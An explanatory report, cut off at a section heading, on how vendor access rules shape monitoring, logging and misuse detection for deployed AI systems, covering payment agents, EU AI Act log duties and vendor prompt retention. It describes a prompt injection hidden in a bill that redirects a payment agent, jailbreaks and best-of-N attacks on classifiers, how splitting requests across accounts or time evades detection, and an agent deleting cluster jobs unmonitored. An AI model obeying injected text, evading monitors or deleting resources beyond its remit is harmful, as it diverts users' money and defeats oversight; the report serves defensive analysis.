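# How rules on vendor access to deployed AI systems affect monitoring and security

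## Who can see into a deployed AI system

Vendor access to a deployed AI system is the ability of the vendor, the company that supplies, hosts or maintains the system, to view, store or change parts of it after another organisation has started using it. The organisation that uses the system in its own work and is responsible for the results is the operator. (EU law calls roughly the same pair "provider" and "deployer".) Few operators build the whole system themselves. They rent a model that runs on someone else's computers, connect it to their own records through another company's software, and rely on both companies to keep it running. Laws, regulators' expectations and contracts can limit what the vendor does inside the system, require it to do certain things there, or allow it access under certain conditions. These access rules usually aim to protect privacy or security, but they also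 determine, often as a side effect, which records of the system's behaviour exist and who can notice when it goes wrong.

### A bank with a payment agent

Suppose a bank in the United States lets an AI agent answer its customers. An agent can act as well as write. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes systems that interpret an objective, plan several steps towards it and use digital services with little human intervention. Adoption in payments is at an early stage, according to the note, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is already preparing for it. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The framework creates no new requirements. Payment agents are among the uses that may draw closer attention,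 according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

A customer asks the bank's agent to pay an electrician's bill and attaches it. The message goes to software from an integrator, a company the bank hired to fit the model into its systems. The software adds the customer's account details and the bank's standing instructions, then sends everything as a prompt to a cloud host. The host's computers run the model, which a separate developer trained, and return an output containing a polite reply and a request to pay $480 to a certain account. The integrator's software checks the request against the bank's limits. If the sum is small enough, the software passes the request to the payment system; otherwise a member of staff has to approve it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super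 Intelligence"* (2026), whose title uses the US government's new name for AI, recommends that banks write such limits into the contract through a "delegation of authority" that sets out what the vendor's agents may do and when they must stop and ask a person.

Five parties have a connection with that payment, and their views of it differ a good deal.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
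|---|---|---|
| Bank (operator) | The customer's message, the payment, any later complaint | How the host runs the model, or what the developer has changed in it |
| Integrator | The assembled prompt, the output, the payment request, errors in its own software | Whether the money reached the right person |
| Cloud host | Prompts and outputs as they pass through; volume, timing and errors for all its customers | Whether the customer wanted the payment |
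| Developer | The model's design, training and test results | The bank's traffic, unless a contract provides for it |
| Regulator | Documents, records and incident reports from the bank | Live activity |

Even the developer of a model may be unable to see what people do with it. Amazon Bedrock, a service of the cloud company AWS, offers models from several developers. AWS copies each model's software into accounts that only AWS runs. According to AWS, developers cannot enter those accounts, so they have no access to the service's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs.

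A single contract term can change who can see into a deployed AI system. When the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could use it on AWS's Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and let people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By the autumn, AWS staff carried out the review, and under the terms in AWS's *Data retention* the text stayed inside AWS. For a bank that used Fable 5 on Bedrock throughout, the company entitled to read its customers' messages would have changed from Anthropic to AWS, even though the model and host stayed the same.

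One company can hold several of the five roles. When a bank rents a model directly from its developer, the developer is also the host, and Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that one large technology company may be developer, integrator and deployer at once. The chain of suppliers may also be longer than the bank knows. Many software companies build on another supplier's model, and Greenberg Traurig warns that a bank may depend on such a "fourth party" without having a contract with it or any view of it. The bank still answers to its regulator for what the system does.

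### Monitoring, logs and incident response

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring roughly as any measurement of a system in use. For questions of access, a narrower definition is more useful, in which monitoring means examining logs, content records or live activity for faults, attacks or misuse.

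A log is an automatic record of what a system or its users did and when. The bank's log for the electrician might give a time, the agent's identifier, a sum and an account number. Content records are the stored prompts and outputs. The difference matters most when something fails. Suppose the attached bill contains a prompt injection, here a line in white type on a white background telling any software that reads it to pay a different account. The log shows a correct-looking payment by an authorised agent, and only the content record shows why the money went to that account. No outage alarm sounds, because the agent is still running. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists agents that keep running while they take unauthorised actions among the risks that conventional technology controls may miss.

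Incident response is the work of containing, investigating, reporting and repairing a fault or attack. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also written for NIST, distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing equipment. An incident is an occurrence that endangers, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or systems, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policy. The arrival of the bill is an event, and the diverted payment is an incident. Investigators need records to tell the two apart.

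The paper divides the work into detecting, responding and recovering, and predicts that most organisations will share it with outside companies. A contract should therefore specify who does what and how far the vendor may act on its own, for instance by switching off a service at once to contain an attack. For the bank, that clause could determine whether the agent stops at midnight or at nine the next morning.

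### Four kinds of vendor access

Privacy rules most often address the storage of content records. The host keeps a copy of each prompt and output for some days or weeks so that software, and sometimes people, can search the copies for misuse. In the bank's case, they contain whatever customers have written about their money, along with the account details that the integrator added.

A vendor can learn a fair amount about a deployed AI system without reading the text it processes. It can collect technical measurements, called telemetry, such as response times, error counts, prompt lengths and how often an agent asks to make a payment. Telemetry is good at revealing breakdowns but poor at revealing mistakes that cause no technical fault. For example, an agent that pays the wrong account quickly and without errors looks healthy in the telemetry. Some vendors can also send a safety signal, a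 short automatic alert that gives the type and severity of suspected misuse but not the underlying text.

Remote login for maintenance is different because the vendor enters the operator's system. For example, an engineer at the integrator might connect from home to find out why payments are stalling. The engineer, or anyone who steals the engineer's password, can then see whatever the account permits and can often change settings too.

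Finally, a vendor can change the model or the software around it. It can do so without access to customer records, and the change can invalidate the tests the bank ran before launch. An agent that ignored hidden instructions in March may follow them in April because the developer has released a new version. Contracts and yearly reviews are poor at catching such changes. In a webcast that SC Media reported on, Demi Ben-Ari of the security company Panorays and the host Joshua Marpet discussed vendors that pass their annual assessment and then add AI months later in a routine update. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* notes that existing vendors can also switch the underlying model or introduce agents under a contract that predates either capability.

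An operator or its regulator may also hold an audit right, a contract term that lets it inspect the vendor's records, controls or premises. The bank may have no contract with the host or the developer. Its audit right against the integrator extends to them only through a flow-down, a duty on the integrator to pass the same terms on to its subcontractors.

### Rules that forbid, require or condition access

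Bedrock's terms on stored content happen to contain an example of each kind of access rule.

A customer can choose zero data retention, under which the vendor does not keep prompts or outputs after answering a request. A customer such as a bank can also block its staff from selecting any other setting.

For Claude Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, however, AWS requires storage. It keeps all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may read what an automatic classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A customer that has forbidden storage gets an error message from these models instead of an answer, unless it has an approved exemption.

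For most of OpenAI's models on the service, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, again for up to 30 days. The bank could therefore come under a different storage rule by choosing a different model, with no change in the law or in its own privacy policy.

### What the bank can detect and handle

Whether a rule helps or harms monitoring depends on what still operates once the rule applies. Monitoring capacity is what an organisation can actually detect and handle, and it has four measures.

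Coverage is the share of the system's activity that leaves a record or raises an alert. The bank has full coverage of payments because every payment passes through its books. It may have no coverage of the reasons for those payments if neither it nor the integrator stores the prompts. Even where records exist, combining them is hard. Rao and colleagues list logs scattered across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. They also cite earlier work that identifies a legal barrier, because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent.

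The retention window is how long records are kept before deletion. Suppose the bank keeps its logs for six months, the minimum the EU's AI Act sets for operators of high-risk systems, while the host keeps content for 30 days. If a customer notices the diverted payment in the seventh week, the bank will still have a log entry proving the payment, but the host will have deleted the text that caused it.

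Reviewers are the people who can judge an alert and act on it. As Greenberg Traurig summarizes the OCC's framework, a reviewer needs expertise, information, capacity and the authority to reject, pause or halt an action, and high-volume approvals can undermine oversight. For example, if the agent handles 20,000 messages a day and one in a hundred raises an alert, reviewers receive 200 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, these take about 33 hours, more than four people's full working day. A bank with two reviewers will leave about half the alerts unread or clear them without properly checking them.

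Response time is the interval between the start of a fault and its containment. An instant transfer leaves the bank within seconds, so a quick response may not recover the first payment, but it limits how many more customers lose money to the same trick.

### A view and a way in

If criminals send the doctored bill to customers of forty banks that use the same host, each bank sees one or two odd payments that look like ordinary disputes. The host, if it stores prompts, has the same hidden sentence in prompts from all forty banks. Nelson and colleagues write that service providers in general may detect malicious activity sooner than their customers can, because they can correlate events across customers, and may be able to use what they learn from one customer's incident to protect the rest.

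Service providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems and may hold sensitive data, so an operator has to allow for a dishonest employee at the provider or a break-in there. For example, an attacker could obtain administrative credentials at a software provider and put its customers' data at risk, or tamper with a vendor's product before the vendor distributes it. If a vendor stores prompts from forty banks, it can use them to detect fraud, but someone could also steal the correspondence of all forty banks' customers from that one store.

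An access rule therefore seldom improves or worsens all four measures at once. If the bank forbids the host to store content, a thief has less to steal, but the host's retention window falls to zero and its coverage shrinks to what an automatic check can catch as each request goes through. Requiring the host to store everything raises coverage but may overwhelm the reviewers. A ban on remote login closes a route that attackers use, but it lengthens the response time when only the integrator's engineers understand the fault.

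How much a bank loses by shutting out its vendors depends on what it can do itself. A large bank that keeps its own copy of every prompt, employs enough reviewers and has engineers on call at night loses little, though it still gives up the comparison with the other thirty-nine banks. A small bank with no copy and no night staff may lose most of its monitoring.

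## Who holds the logs of a hosted AI system

A hosted AI system runs on the vendor's or a cloud company's computers. The vendor's software writes the log, the vendor's servers store it, and the operator receives only the parts the vendor makes available through an interface. A bank that wants its own record of what an AI agent did, for example, usually has to get much of it from the vendor.

### From the action to the search

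If an employee of the bank uploads a customer's loan file to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, Anthropic's servers write a log entry. According to Anthropic's customer documentation, an entry records the time, the type of event, the file or conversation affected and, where available, the person, network address, device and program behind the event. The published list of events also includes signing in, inviting a colleague, changing who may see a project, and creating or deleting a conversation.

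The entry stays on Anthropic's servers until an owner of the bank's account requests an export. Anthropic then gathers the entries from the past 180 days and emails the owner a download link that works for 24 hours. The security team can load the file into its own search tool and see who uploaded what on Tuesday. It cannot see what the employee asked Claude to do with the loan file, because the export includes only the identifiers of conversations, not their titles or text. To get the text, the account's primary owner has to run a separate data export.

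Almost every event on the list concerns the customer's own users and administrators. One exception is an export of the organisation's entire data, for which the entry includes whether Anthropic started it. The list has no event for a change of model version or for an alert from one of the vendor's automatic checks, although either could explain a change in an assistant's behaviour from one day to the next.

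Anthropic offers customers two other ways to get records. The Compliance API lets a customer's software request them directly. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send events to a system the customer chooses, using OpenTelemetry, an open format for sending records of one program's activity to another.

| Route | What it carries | Who can use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-log export | Who did what, when and from where | Enterprise plan | Last 180 days; no titles or text; closed to customers who hold their own encryption keys |
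| Compliance API | Chats, files, projects, logins and administrators' changes; transcripts of some agent sessions, in beta | Enterprise plan; different data for customers of the Claude Platform | Leaves out several ways of running the agents |
| OpenTelemetry from Cowork | Prompts, responses, tool use and errors | Team and Enterprise plans | Customer needs a system to receive the events |

How quickly a log entry arrives matters as much as what it contains. Knowles, a researcher at the monitoring company Datadog, treats 24 hours as the standard time to wait for events to reach Microsoft 365's audit log. An entry that arrives a day late is good evidence for an investigation, but it cannot help anyone stop an agent while it is sending money to the wrong account.

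### Entries that were never written

An operator that exports its logs on time still depends on the vendor to have recorded everything. On 4 July 2025 the chief technology officer of Pistachio, a company that sells security training, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes read a file and reported its contents while the audit log showed no access. As Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains, the log should show that Copilot opened the file on the user's behalf. A user could suppress that entry by wording the request in a certain way, or by accident. Copilot's access does not produce the ordinary entry for a user opening a file, so the log held no other record of it. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual log entry.

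Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it in August 2025. Because the fix reached customers automatically, Microsoft issued no public vulnerability number, and it told Pistachio that it had no plans to disclose the fault. *AI assistant*, a report by the German technology news outlet heise, also found that Microsoft had informed neither the affected customers nor the public. According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft's rating and fix confirm the fault, but Pistachio doesn't say how many log entries are missing. An organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 may therefore hold an incomplete log without knowing which entries are missing.

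Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product with which companies build their own agents, had a different logging gap. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, tested four actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged: changing an agent's login settings, changing its conversation logging, sharing it with more users and publishing a new version. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, none of the four left a log entry. Someone with editing rights could have opened an internal agent to anonymous outsiders and turned off the logging of their conversations, and the security team would have had no record of either change. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four actions by early October. In November the entries for two of them were missing again, and in March 2026 Knowles still could not get them to appear consistently. Microsoft replied that its engineers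 could not reproduce the problem.

People outside Microsoft found both faults by carrying out an action and then looking for its log entry. An operator can run the same test on its own account after every product update with little effort, and it has few other ways to discover a missing entry. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a log-signing tool, recommends cryptographically signing each of an agent's actions and linking each signature to the one before it, so that later changes can be detected. Signing would not have revealed either of Microsoft's faults if the logging software never produced an entry to sign.

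### Activity left out by design

Vendors sometimes disclose gaps in their logs. In March 2026 Anthropic warned customers that activity in Cowork, its AI agent, did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and advised them not to enable Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail. Cowork stored its conversation history on each user's own computer, so if an employee's agent had mishandled a customer's file at a bank, the security team would have had to retrieve the history from that employee's computer. Team and Enterprise customers could receive events through OpenTelemetry, but Anthropic cautioned that these did not replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

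By August 2026 Anthropic had closed much of this gap with a beta feature, described in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, that lets Enterprise customers retrieve transcripts of sessions in Cowork and in Claude Code, its programming agent. A transcript contains the prompts, the responses, the content of the agent's tool calls, a verified user identity and the time of each message. Anthropic's servers hold these transcripts, so the operator's ability to see more of what its staff do depends on the vendor storing more of what they write.

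The feature does not cover Claude Code on the web, Claude Code used through the Claude Platform, or any session on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. Bedrock prevents model developers from accessing customers' text, so Anthropic's audit interface has nothing to return for sessions there. A bank that runs some agents through Anthropic and others through Bedrock would have to combine two sets of records, probably in different formats, to follow one employee's work across both.

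The logs an operator can get also depend on its subscription. Anthropic provides audit logs and Cowork transcripts only on the Enterprise plan. A company on the Team plan can still receive Cowork events through OpenTelemetry if it has a system to collect them. Vendors of ordinary cloud software have faced criticism for similar terms. Pistachio reports that the US government objected when Microsoft charged more for audit logs, and that a senator called audit logging an essential security feature. Small operators are the most likely to choose a cheaper plan, and they often lack the staff to build a substitute for the missing logs.

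### What the EU's AI Act asks of each party

Today, who holds the logs of a hosted AI system depends mostly on contracts and price lists. The EU's AI Act will add legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. One example is a hosted service that a retailer in the EU rents to rank job applicants.

Under Article 12, whose text appears on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people notice when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and support both the vendor's monitoring after sale and the operator's monitoring during use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the start and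 end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The vendor of a recruitment service, for example, has to work out which events to log to meet the general purposes. Help Net Security points out that the Act prescribes no log format and does not use the word "tamper-proof".

Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen adds that the vendor must give the authorities access to the logs on request and must explain to operators how to collect, store and interpret them. Its example, which fits the retailer well, is a service that begins to systematically reject applicants from one area. The pattern might go unnoticed in individual decisions, but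 a reviewer could find it in the logs.

Article 26 sets out the retailer's own duties as operator. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the operator must monitor the system following the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think that use may present a risk, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. After a serious incident it must tell the vendor first, and if it cannot reach the vendor, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the operator instead. It must also keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law, and they keep the logs with the documents that law already requires.

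In the scheme that Teichmann describes, the vendor with duties under Articles 12 and 19 is the integrator that puts the finished system on the market. A cloud host or model developer that only supplies the integrator may hold the most detailed technical records without being the "provider" of the recruitment service. Article 25 therefore requires the integrator and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and help that the integrator needs to comply. A 2026 amendment made breaches of that duty punishable by fines. Article 26 does not require a similar agreement between the integrator and the retailer.

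### "Under their control"

If the vendor stores all the logs and the retailer cannot export them, Article 26 could be read literally to mean that the retailer has nothing to keep. The vendor would still hold the entries for six months and could show them to an authority. The retailer's recruiters know that the shop in the northern suburb has stopped receiving local candidates, but they could not look at the entries. The vendor would have to explain how the logging works, but that is less useful than a copy of the entries.

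Agent Liability EU, an anonymous website and so a weak authority, interprets the condition as an allowance for the many cloud systems whose vendors hold the logs. It concludes that an operator without access to the logs cannot comply, so the retailer would have to secure access in its contract before using the service.

The best support for this view is the monitoring duty, which requires the retailer to monitor the service no matter who holds the logs. Article 12 also lists the operator's monitoring as one of the log's purposes. If the vendor instructs operators to review the logs, an operator without access to them is in breach from the first day.

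There are also good reasons to doubt the contract reading. The legislators limited the retention duty to logs under the operator's control, and that condition would have little effect if every operator had to bring every log under its control. Monitoring does not always require logs. For example, the instructions might require the retailer to compare a sample of rankings with its recruiters' own judgement each month, which it could do from its personnel files. The contract reading therefore seems right for systems whose faults show up only in the logs, but too strong as a general rule about retention. A cautious operator would ask for access in both cases, because negotiating an export before signing is easier than arguing about the meaning of "control" after an incident.

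It is also unclear how much access amounts to control. A retailer that can download a log at any time arguably controls it, even if the log is stored on the vendor's servers. The retailer would then have to make sure that the entries are kept for the full six months. An export that reaches back 180 days, like Anthropic's, falls slightly short, because six calendar months contain at least 181 days. An operator relying on such an export would need to run it on a schedule and store the results itself. A useful contract would therefore cover the fields in the log, the delay before entries appear, the retention window, access after the contract ends, and notice of any new feature that the log leaves out.

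Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Most mid-sized companies had retention policies, but they often could not prove that the policies covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. Some teams assumed that the vendor's documents would also cover the operator's duties. Sharma sells advice on the subject and the sample is small, so the finding illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

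Official guidance may settle some of these questions. The 2026 amendment lists Article 26 among the provisions that the European Commission's guidelines are to explain. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, the Commission promised separate guidance on the obligations of vendors and operators. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

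### The delay to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts. The amendment did not change the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

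The standards may arrive in time, but with little time to spare. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, which would leave vendors about six months to adapt. ISO, the international standards body, had a separate standard on AI system logging in the last steps before publication in June 2026.

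Some systems will stay exempt for longer. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so a vendor may keep selling more units of an unchanged design. For systems intended for public authorities, vendors and operators must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. How long the exemption lasts for a hosted service will depend on whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change. If it does, a vendor that replaces its model every few months would soon lose the exemption. Otherwise, the retailer could use a ranking service for years without any logging duty under the Act, even though the ranking model has changed several times.

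### Six months, but no longer than necessary

The Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than necessary. A recruitment service's logs contain a lot of personal data, including the names of the recruiters who reviewed each decision and often details of the applicants.

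The six-month minimum helps the retailer to some extent. According to datenschutz notizen, a privacy officer can cite it to argue that keeping the logs that long is necessary. But Article 26 makes the minimum subject to other EU and national law, "in particular" the law on personal data. The argument can therefore be circular, because the AI Act requires six months unless privacy law provides otherwise, and privacy law allows whatever retention is necessary, which depends partly on the AI Act. The 2026 amendment restated that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. Teichmann calls for coordinated guidance from AI and data protection authorities. Changes to the GDPR itself were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared in summer 2026.

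An operator can reduce the conflict between retaining logs and deleting personal data by storing names and CVs outside the log. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the retailer after two months to delete everything about them. If the log identifies applicants by a reference number, the retailer can delete the name and CV and keep an entry showing that the service ranked someone 214th on 3 March. If the vendor's software copies the whole CV into the log, the minimum retention period for logs also becomes an argument for keeping the CV. The vendor usually decides what the log contains, so the operator has to raise this before buying.

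When the retailer uses its contractual access to export the vendor's log entries, two organisations hold the same personal data, each with its own retention schedule and its own staff who can read it. The retailer can then search the logs without the vendor's help, but the data can be stolen from either organisation, and someone has to make sure that entries deleted from one copy are also deleted from the other.

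Face recognition systems allow less choice about what to log, because Article 12 requires the log to include the input that led to a match, which may be a picture of a person's face. For one police use, Article 26 itself specifies when data must be deleted. Officers who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search, but they must still record their use of the system in the police file.

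## Vendor retention of prompts and the detection of misuse

A log does not show what a user asked for, so a vendor looking for misuse has to examine the text. Anthropic and OpenAI both run software that checks each request as the model answers it. They disagree about whether a vendor must also keep records of the text for some weeks to look for misuse that is visible only across several requests.

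A vendor that searches retained prompts for misuse may find strangers using the model to write malware, or a thief using an operator's stolen API key, the secret code that identifies the operator's software to the vendor. Operators therefore have reason to want such a search, but they also have reason to fear it, because the records the vendor would search for the thief contain their confidential business information.

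### From classifier to human reviewer

Screening begins with classifiers, smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or the model's answer is harmful. On Claude Fable 5, they cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

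Frequent mistakes are tolerable in a classifier that only swaps one answer for another. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", which means that the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way round these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model until 1 July. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often.

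People can get around Anthropic's classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to defeat a model's safeguards. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect an attacker before the attacker uses one at scale.

Detecting some kinds of misuse involves comparing requests with one another. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Software can recognise this method from the whole series of prompts but may miss it when checking them one at a time.

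Human review is the last step, and reviewers can read only a tiny part of the traffic. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives figures for the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal use of AI. One model checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic involving tool use. After a further filter removes false alarms, researchers examine about 50 sequences of actions a week. Customer screening covers different traffic but faces the same shortage of human reviewers. Anthropic wants to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks across many users with little or no human involvement.

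Vendors can detect some misuse without a history of past prompts. They recognise known images of child sexual abuse by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of those images. This method produced 12,614 of the roughly 14,800 reports of such abuse that Anthropic counted between January and June 2026.

### An invented campaign of 200 requests

A calculation with invented numbers shows why vendors want to look across requests. Suppose a classifier scores every request, and the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Requests from a criminal campaign look almost the same but score 0.3 higher on average. All scores are independent. The vendor sets its alarm so that one harmless test in 10,000 triggers it, which puts the threshold 3.72 standard deviations above the mean.

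A campaign request starts 0.3 closer to the threshold, so it triggers the alarm with a probability of about 0.00031, three times the harmless rate. Over 200 requests, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.00031)^200, or about 6%.

If the vendor adds up all 200 scores and tests the total, the extra 0.3 per request comes to 60, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of requests, to about 14.1. The campaign's expected total is therefore 4.24 standard deviations above the harmless average, past the threshold of 3.72, and the test flags the campaign with a probability of about 70%.

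Criminals can respond by spreading the campaign over ten accounts that the vendor cannot link. Each account sends 20 requests, so its total is only 1.34 standard deviations above average, and the chance that at least one of the ten triggers an alarm is about 8%.

| Test | Chance of detecting the campaign | Chance of a false alarm for an innocent user with 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Each request singly | 6% | 2% |
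| Sum of all 200 requests | 70% | 0.01% |
| Ten unlinked accounts, each summed | 8% | 0.01% per account |

False alarms matter as much as detections. Among a million innocent users, testing each prompt separately would wrongly flag about 20,000 people, while testing each user's summed scores would wrongly flag about 100, few enough for a team of reviewers to investigate properly.

Spreading requests beyond the retention window has a similar effect to splitting them across accounts. If the criminals spread the 200 requests evenly over 60 days and the vendor tests each 30-day half separately, its chance of detecting them drops from 70% to about 42%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argues it needs to store data for a meaningful period but doesn't argue that the period has to be 30 days.

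Summing scores is less reliable on real traffic. A security consultancy whose legitimate work scores 0.3 above average would trigger the summed alarm as often as the criminals do. Even a correlation of 0.01 between one user's scores, which could easily arise if the user repeats the same kind of task, raises the summed test's false alarm rate from 0.01% to about 1.6%. If a thief sends the 200 requests through the stolen key of a company that sends 9,800 ordinary ones, a sum over the whole account detects the thief only about once in a thousand attempts, so the vendor first has to work out which requests belong together.

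To add up scores, the vendor needs to keep only a running total for each account, not any text. The calculation is therefore a good argument for keeping some record between requests, but a weaker one for storing prompts. Stored text becomes useful when the total is not enough. With it, the vendor can group requests by subject, find the same wording in accounts that seem unrelated, run a better classifier over last week's traffic, or have a person check whether the customer claiming to be a consultancy is one.

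### What stored records have revealed

The most direct evidence that retaining prompts helps detect misuse comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers take over a customer's account or API key and use it against that customer's own systems, data, employees or customers. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Outsiders cannot check the claim because the description includes neither the number of cases nor any details about them, but it is plausible, since individual requests made with a stolen key can look ordinary.

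Stored text also helped Anthropic make up for a failure of its live screening. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off for outside contractors who give feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic could check for misuse only because it had kept transcripts. It later ran a newer model over them. Apart from deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

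In another case from the same risk report, one of Anthropic's own agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and the company noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no record to confirm this because neither the employee's use of AI nor the agent's actions were monitored.

Monitoring can also miss misuse that an outside tip reveals. A few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access stayed open for several weeks until someone told Anthropic, which closed it the same day.

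Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage built agents that rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, criminals stole AI API keys during break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

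Campaigns like these unfold over many requests and would be hard to reconstruct from isolated alerts. But Anthropic does not say which of its discoveries depended on stored text. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, to which the 30-day rule does not apply. Anthropic therefore found these campaigns under its older terms, which already let it store most customers' text. The cases are good evidence that investigating misuse works, but not of how much Anthropic misses in accounts with zero data retention, which the new rule changed.

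### What zero data retention removes

By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days for customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. These logs may contain prompts, outputs and the classifiers' results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic keeps text from its most capable models for at least 30 days. On AWS's Bedrock, the retention period depends on the model, as described earlier.

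OpenAI grants zero data retention only to customers it has approved, so a criminal cannot simply sign up for it. However, anyone who steals an approved customer's key gets the same privacy. The live classifiers still run on these customers' traffic. OpenAI's existing checks for them judge each interaction individually, which gave a 6% chance of detection in the invented example.

The name also promises more than the arrangement delivers, because several kinds of data can remain on OpenAI's computers.

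| Data at OpenAI | By default | With zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs in abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | None, apart from flagged images |
| Answers saved by the Responses interface | At least 30 days | None |
| Uploaded files, stored conversations, batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them | May remain, because these features are not eligible |
| Encrypted working data that speeds up repeated prompts | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
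| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |
| Log of administrators' changes | Unaffected | Unaffected |

An operator that buys zero data retention but lets its developers upload customer files therefore still stores those files with the vendor. If its agent calls a tool run by another company, the text sent to that tool also falls under that company's retention policy. As the last row shows, zero data retention does not affect OpenAI's administrative log, so the operator's security team can still see who created an API key or changed a setting.

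### Why hospitals, banks and law firms want it

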